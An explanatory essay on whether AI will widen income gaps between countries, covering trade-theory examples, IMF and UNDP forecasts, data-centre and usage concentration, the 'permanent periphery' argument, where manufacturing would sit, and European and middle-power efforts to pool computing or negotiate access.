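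| Rest of the world's income | 89.4 | 98.0 |

World output rises by 4 per cent, but the developing country's income falls by 13 per cent. Its people work as much and make as many goods as before, but they can now buy less with each one.

The rest of the world gains more than twice what the developing country loses, so the winners could compensate that country and still come out ahead. Within one country, a government could arrange such compensation through taxes and benefits. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that most governments care mainly about their own citizens.

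The innovation doesn't always hurt the country that sells labour. It raises the value of labour by increasing world output, but lowers it by replacing some labour. If the world in the example had a little over four times as much capital, the two effects would cancel out.

The innovation also makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment. If the long-run return on capital is fixed and production needs only capital and labour, workers always end up better off. In the example, capital would grow from 150 to about 254 before its return fell back to the old level. The developing country's income would then be about 32, which is 13 per cent higher than at the start.

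The loss would therefore be temporary, though a country close to subsistence might not be able to wait for the recovery. Workers can also lose permanently if production depends on land or another resource in fixed supply. As capital accumulates, the owners of that resource may get all the gains and more.

Countries that export natural resources face a similar danger. If AI helped the world use less oil, an oil exporter could lose much of the income it uses to buy food. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce overall energy demand, although they noted that data centres use a lot of electricity.

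A country can also lose domestic income. When a local bank replaces its clerks with a foreign company's AI, it pays fees abroad instead of wages at home, and the tax base shrinks, as in the earlier simulation of licence fees. Korinek and Stiglitz think the leading AI nations could become "superstar countries" that collect these profits from everyone else. A government with less revenue and more dependence on a foreign supplier is also in a weaker position to negotiate, because it cannot easily refuse the supplier's terms.

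### What do the forecasts show?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published some of the most detailed estimates by region. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) simulated how much AI would raise output over ten years, assuming either large or small productivity gains.

| Region | Large gains | Small gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
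| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

These differences come mainly from exposure, which is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect strongly, and preparedness, which combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The model multiplies the two measures, so a country with two-thirds of America's exposure and half its preparedness gets a third of America's productivity gain.

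Every region gains, and the divergence is small. Even with large gains, the United States' share of world output would rise only from about 25.1 per cent to about 25.4 per cent.

But the model leaves out much of what could make a country poorer. It assumes AI raises productivity everywhere and doesn't focus on AI replacing workers. It includes no unemployment or foreign ownership of firms, and its main version assumes that every country has unrestricted access to AI. Cerutti and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Alonso and four co-authors, which found that better robots could reduce output in developing countries, especially by replacing unskilled workers.

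In another version, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have restricted access to AI, which halves their productivity gains. Their output then rises by about one percentage point less on average, and the gain in the United States is more than three times that in low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries would narrow the gap but not close it.

Exchange-rate changes in the model help poorer countries. AI raises productivity in services rarely traded across borders, such as health care and education, more in the United States than in other regions. This lowers the real value of the dollar, which makes American goods cheaper for foreign buyers. Korinek and Stiglitz, by contrast, expect poorer countries' terms of trade to worsen because they assume that AI replaces the labour in those countries' exports.

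Which account fits better depends on the kind of work AI replaces. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries. Language models can already do a lot of office work but cannot sew clothes. Countries that export call-centre and software services, such as India and the Philippines, may therefore be the first to lose exports. Bangladesh, which mainly exports clothes, may be safer until robots become cheap and skilful enough to make them.

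*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), suggests that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If that lasted for ten years, the region's output would be about 22 per cent higher, roughly six times the gain the IMF model gives China when productivity gains are large. But UNDP warns that unmanaged AI could widen inequality between countries, because they start with different skills, infrastructure and institutions.

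The US Council of Economic Advisers expects AI to accelerate economic divergence and the United States to benefit most if current investment and policy trends continue, according to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*. The Council focuses on long-term trends and sets aside the risk of short-term volatility. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reports the Council's view that AI could greatly increase the output of "countries that embrace it". America's lead in investment is strong evidence that it will build much of the world's AI, but weaker evidence about who will gain from using it.

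### Who has the computers, and who uses the AI?

High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people. According to World Bank figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, in June 2025 they had 77 per cent of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many companies. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. That gave high-income countries about 16 times as much capacity per person as the rest of the world. The figures don't cover data centres that large technology companies build for their own use, many of which are American, so the real gap is probably wider.

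AI use is much less concentrated. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years and that nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries. But usage ranges from two in three people in some rich countries to about one in twenty in many low-income ones.

Microsoft estimates that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, while the United States came twenty-fourth. A country can therefore use AI widely without developing the best models. But these figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a company that has reorganised its work around AI.

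Most of these users depend on American companies. A RAND study found that American services received 93 per cent of visits to the main AI chatbot websites in August 2025. Chinese services briefly reached 13 per cent after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then settled at about 6 per cent. Website visits leave out firms that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, so China's real share of use may be larger. RAND also cautioned that users could move to another service if switching remained easy.

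### The permanent periphery

Many people in San Francisco fear that AI will leave most workers in a "permanent underclass", unable to improve their position. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in *Asterisk*, Leicht argues that whole countries face a greater risk of this than American workers do. Americans can vote for a government that taxes and regulates AI companies, an option people don't have in the 193 countries that Leicht counts as having no leading AI developer.

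Leicht assumes that AI progress will continue and that American developers will receive most of the gains. He expects access to the best models to become less equal. Developers and the US government have reason to favour American customers because wider access makes it easier for rivals to copy a model by distillation and for criminals to misuse it, and because there may not be enough computing power to serve everyone.

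According to Leicht, the first list of organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos in April 2026 included no foreign firms or governments. When the company wanted to add more organisations, the US government intervened. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht adds that the government later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, and that this effectively cut off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

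A two-month delay would matter little for translating a letter, but it could matter a great deal in hacking or financial trading, where the quality a user needs depends on what the opponent has.

Leicht is most worried that a government that fears dependence might require its agencies and firms to buy domestic AI, even if it is worse. Firms using worse AI would become less competitive and need protection too, so the government would have to shield more and more of the economy.

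Suppose domestic AI makes a country's firms 10 per cent more productive, while the best foreign AI makes their competitors 30 per cent more productive. If costs were equal before, the domestic firms' costs are now about 18 per cent higher than their competitors'. A tariff of 18 per cent could protect their sales at home but would not help their exports, much as a duty on British cloth could not have won back India's foreign customers.

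South Korea and Taiwan protected some industries and later succeeded in world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they hoped to catch. Leicht doubts that ageing European economies could repeat that success while the leading AI countries were speeding up.

The loss he describes is mostly relative. People on the periphery might live well by today's standards, and some new technology would still reach them, but they couldn't influence the leading powers and might not be able to defend themselves against them.

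Leicht recommends that countries negotiate access to the best AI while they still have something to offer. American developers need sites and electricity for data centres, and a country could provide these in return for guaranteed access. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such an agreement because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. The United Arab Emirates has taken a similar approach. In late 2025, a very large data centre with OpenAI as a partner was under construction in Abu Dhabi.

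The argument has two weak points. The first is its assumption that American developers will keep most of the gains, which may not hold while several developers compete. The second is that a good open-weight model would make restricted access less harmful for most work, though Leicht notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from publishing their best models.

Countries without frontier AI could also lose the value of their data-centre sites. If a developer needs three sites and ten countries can provide one, the countries have to compete by offering better terms, so the winners may get little in return. A host also loses bargaining power as the chips at its site age, because the developer can install the next generation somewhere else.

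### Where would the factories be?

Davidson's essay for Forethought gives a reason to expect a better outcome. Even if the United States leads in AGI, most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. AI can supply ideas and instructions, but someone still has to make the product. American companies would therefore gain a great deal by working with foreign manufacturers, and competition among the American companies would make it hard for any of them to refuse.

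In Davidson's example, German workers build robots under an AI's instructions. Those robots would be in Germany, and if they could make more robots, most of the next generation would be too. The same would happen in other manufacturing countries, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States. An American ban on selling AI services abroad would cost the developers much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

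Davidson's scenario is almost the reverse of Korinek and Stiglitz's example, in which machines replace the labour that developing countries sell. In Davidson's scenario, AI first replaces mental work, which makes manual workers and factories more valuable. Both could be right at different times. A country might benefit while AI made its manual workers more valuable, then lose that advantage once robots were cheaper than people.

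Davidson also asks whether American companies could gradually buy the factories. If an AI company charged annual fees equal to 5 per cent of the value of a country's factories and spent them all on shares in those factories, it would own half of them after ten years. The host government could slow this by limiting foreign ownership or taxing the fees. Davidson adds that American companies might instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology.

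Other countries also control things that AI developers need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Japan produces roughly 90 per cent of two essential chipmaking materials. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, and Qatar is an important source of the helium that chip factories use.

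These positions are valuable but not permanent. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, partly because the United States wants to depend less on Taiwan. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge chip production to reach only about 28 per cent by 2032. The 2026 war with Iran exposed another weakness when Iran's attempts to block ships in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of energy and helium.

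Most countries with this kind of leverage are not among those most at risk of an absolute loss. The Netherlands can refuse to sell a machine that nobody else makes, but a poor country that exports clothes or telephone support has many competitors, so its customers could easily replace it.

Cheap AI may still be very useful to such a country. Kenya's M-Pesa service let people send money and save by mobile phone before most of them had access to a bank branch. Cerutti and colleagues cite it as an example of a country skipping an older technology. AI tools could similarly help a clinic with few doctors. But better health care would not automatically replace lost export income, which the country needs to pay for imports.

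### Attempts to combine

By IMF figures, countries other than the United States and China produce about 58 per cent of world output, more than the half Davidson thinks a trading bloc needs to outgrow everyone else. But these countries have no common government and no frontier AI developer of their own, and a stronger country can offer some of them separate deals.

European countries have gone further than most in sharing computing. In 2018 they created EuroHPC, an organisation that buys supercomputers jointly and lets researchers and companies across Europe use them. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025. It uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million, half from the EU and half from German governments. EuroHPC also chose 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and smaller companies computing time and technical help.

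In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. EU governments approved the legal changes for them in January 2026, when the projects were still at the planning stage. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, while Anson Ho expects leading American developers to have data centres with millions of chips. The fund is about 3 per cent of the $807 billion that Anthropic alone may spend on computing under its agreements.

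The plan shows how members' interests differ. Groups in 16 countries proposed 60 sites, so most of the groups will be disappointed. AI use also varies widely between members. Businesses in Romania adopt it at about an eighth of the Danish rate, so they would probably use less of the shared computing. France is replacing some Microsoft products in its government with domestic ones, while some eastern members rely heavily on American military protection and have more reason to avoid a dispute with the United States. Any centre that uses Nvidia chips would still depend on American export policy.

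Some people want a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments have funded together since the 1950s. CERN's members can share its discoveries because these rarely give one member a commercial or military advantage over another. A frontier AI model would give both kinds of advantage, so its owners would have to agree on who could use it, sell it and shut it down.

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. Middle powers are countries with significant resources but much less power than the United States or China. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. The speech didn't commit them to a shared budget or a joint AI developer.

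A partnership called Current AI began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It supports open data and tools for the public good, which could help poorer countries use AI. But its funding is far too little to build a competitor to the leading models, and Google is among its backers.

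Joint purchasing would cost less than building a frontier model. A group of countries could negotiate one contract for AI access, with equal service for every member and a long notice period before the seller could cut anyone off. EU members did something similar for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, when they let the European Commission negotiate for them and promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. Germany nevertheless arranged 30 million extra doses from BioNTech, a German company. The joint contracts survived, but Germany had its own connection to a supplier and found it hard to rely on them alone.

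Access to AI would create the same temptation. Japan and South Korea, which supply essential materials and memory chips, joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership when it began in December 2025, and India joined two months later. By joining, each may get better terms from the United States than it would expect from a coalition of weaker countries.

Such a coalition could still work if it rewarded its strongest members. Suppose one country controls an important chip input and could get benefits worth 8 from its own deal with the leader. Nine others could get nothing alone, but all ten together could get 30. If they split this equally, each would get 3 and the strongest member would leave. If they gave it 9, the others could still get more than 2 each, but they would have to accept that the largest share went to the country that needed help least.
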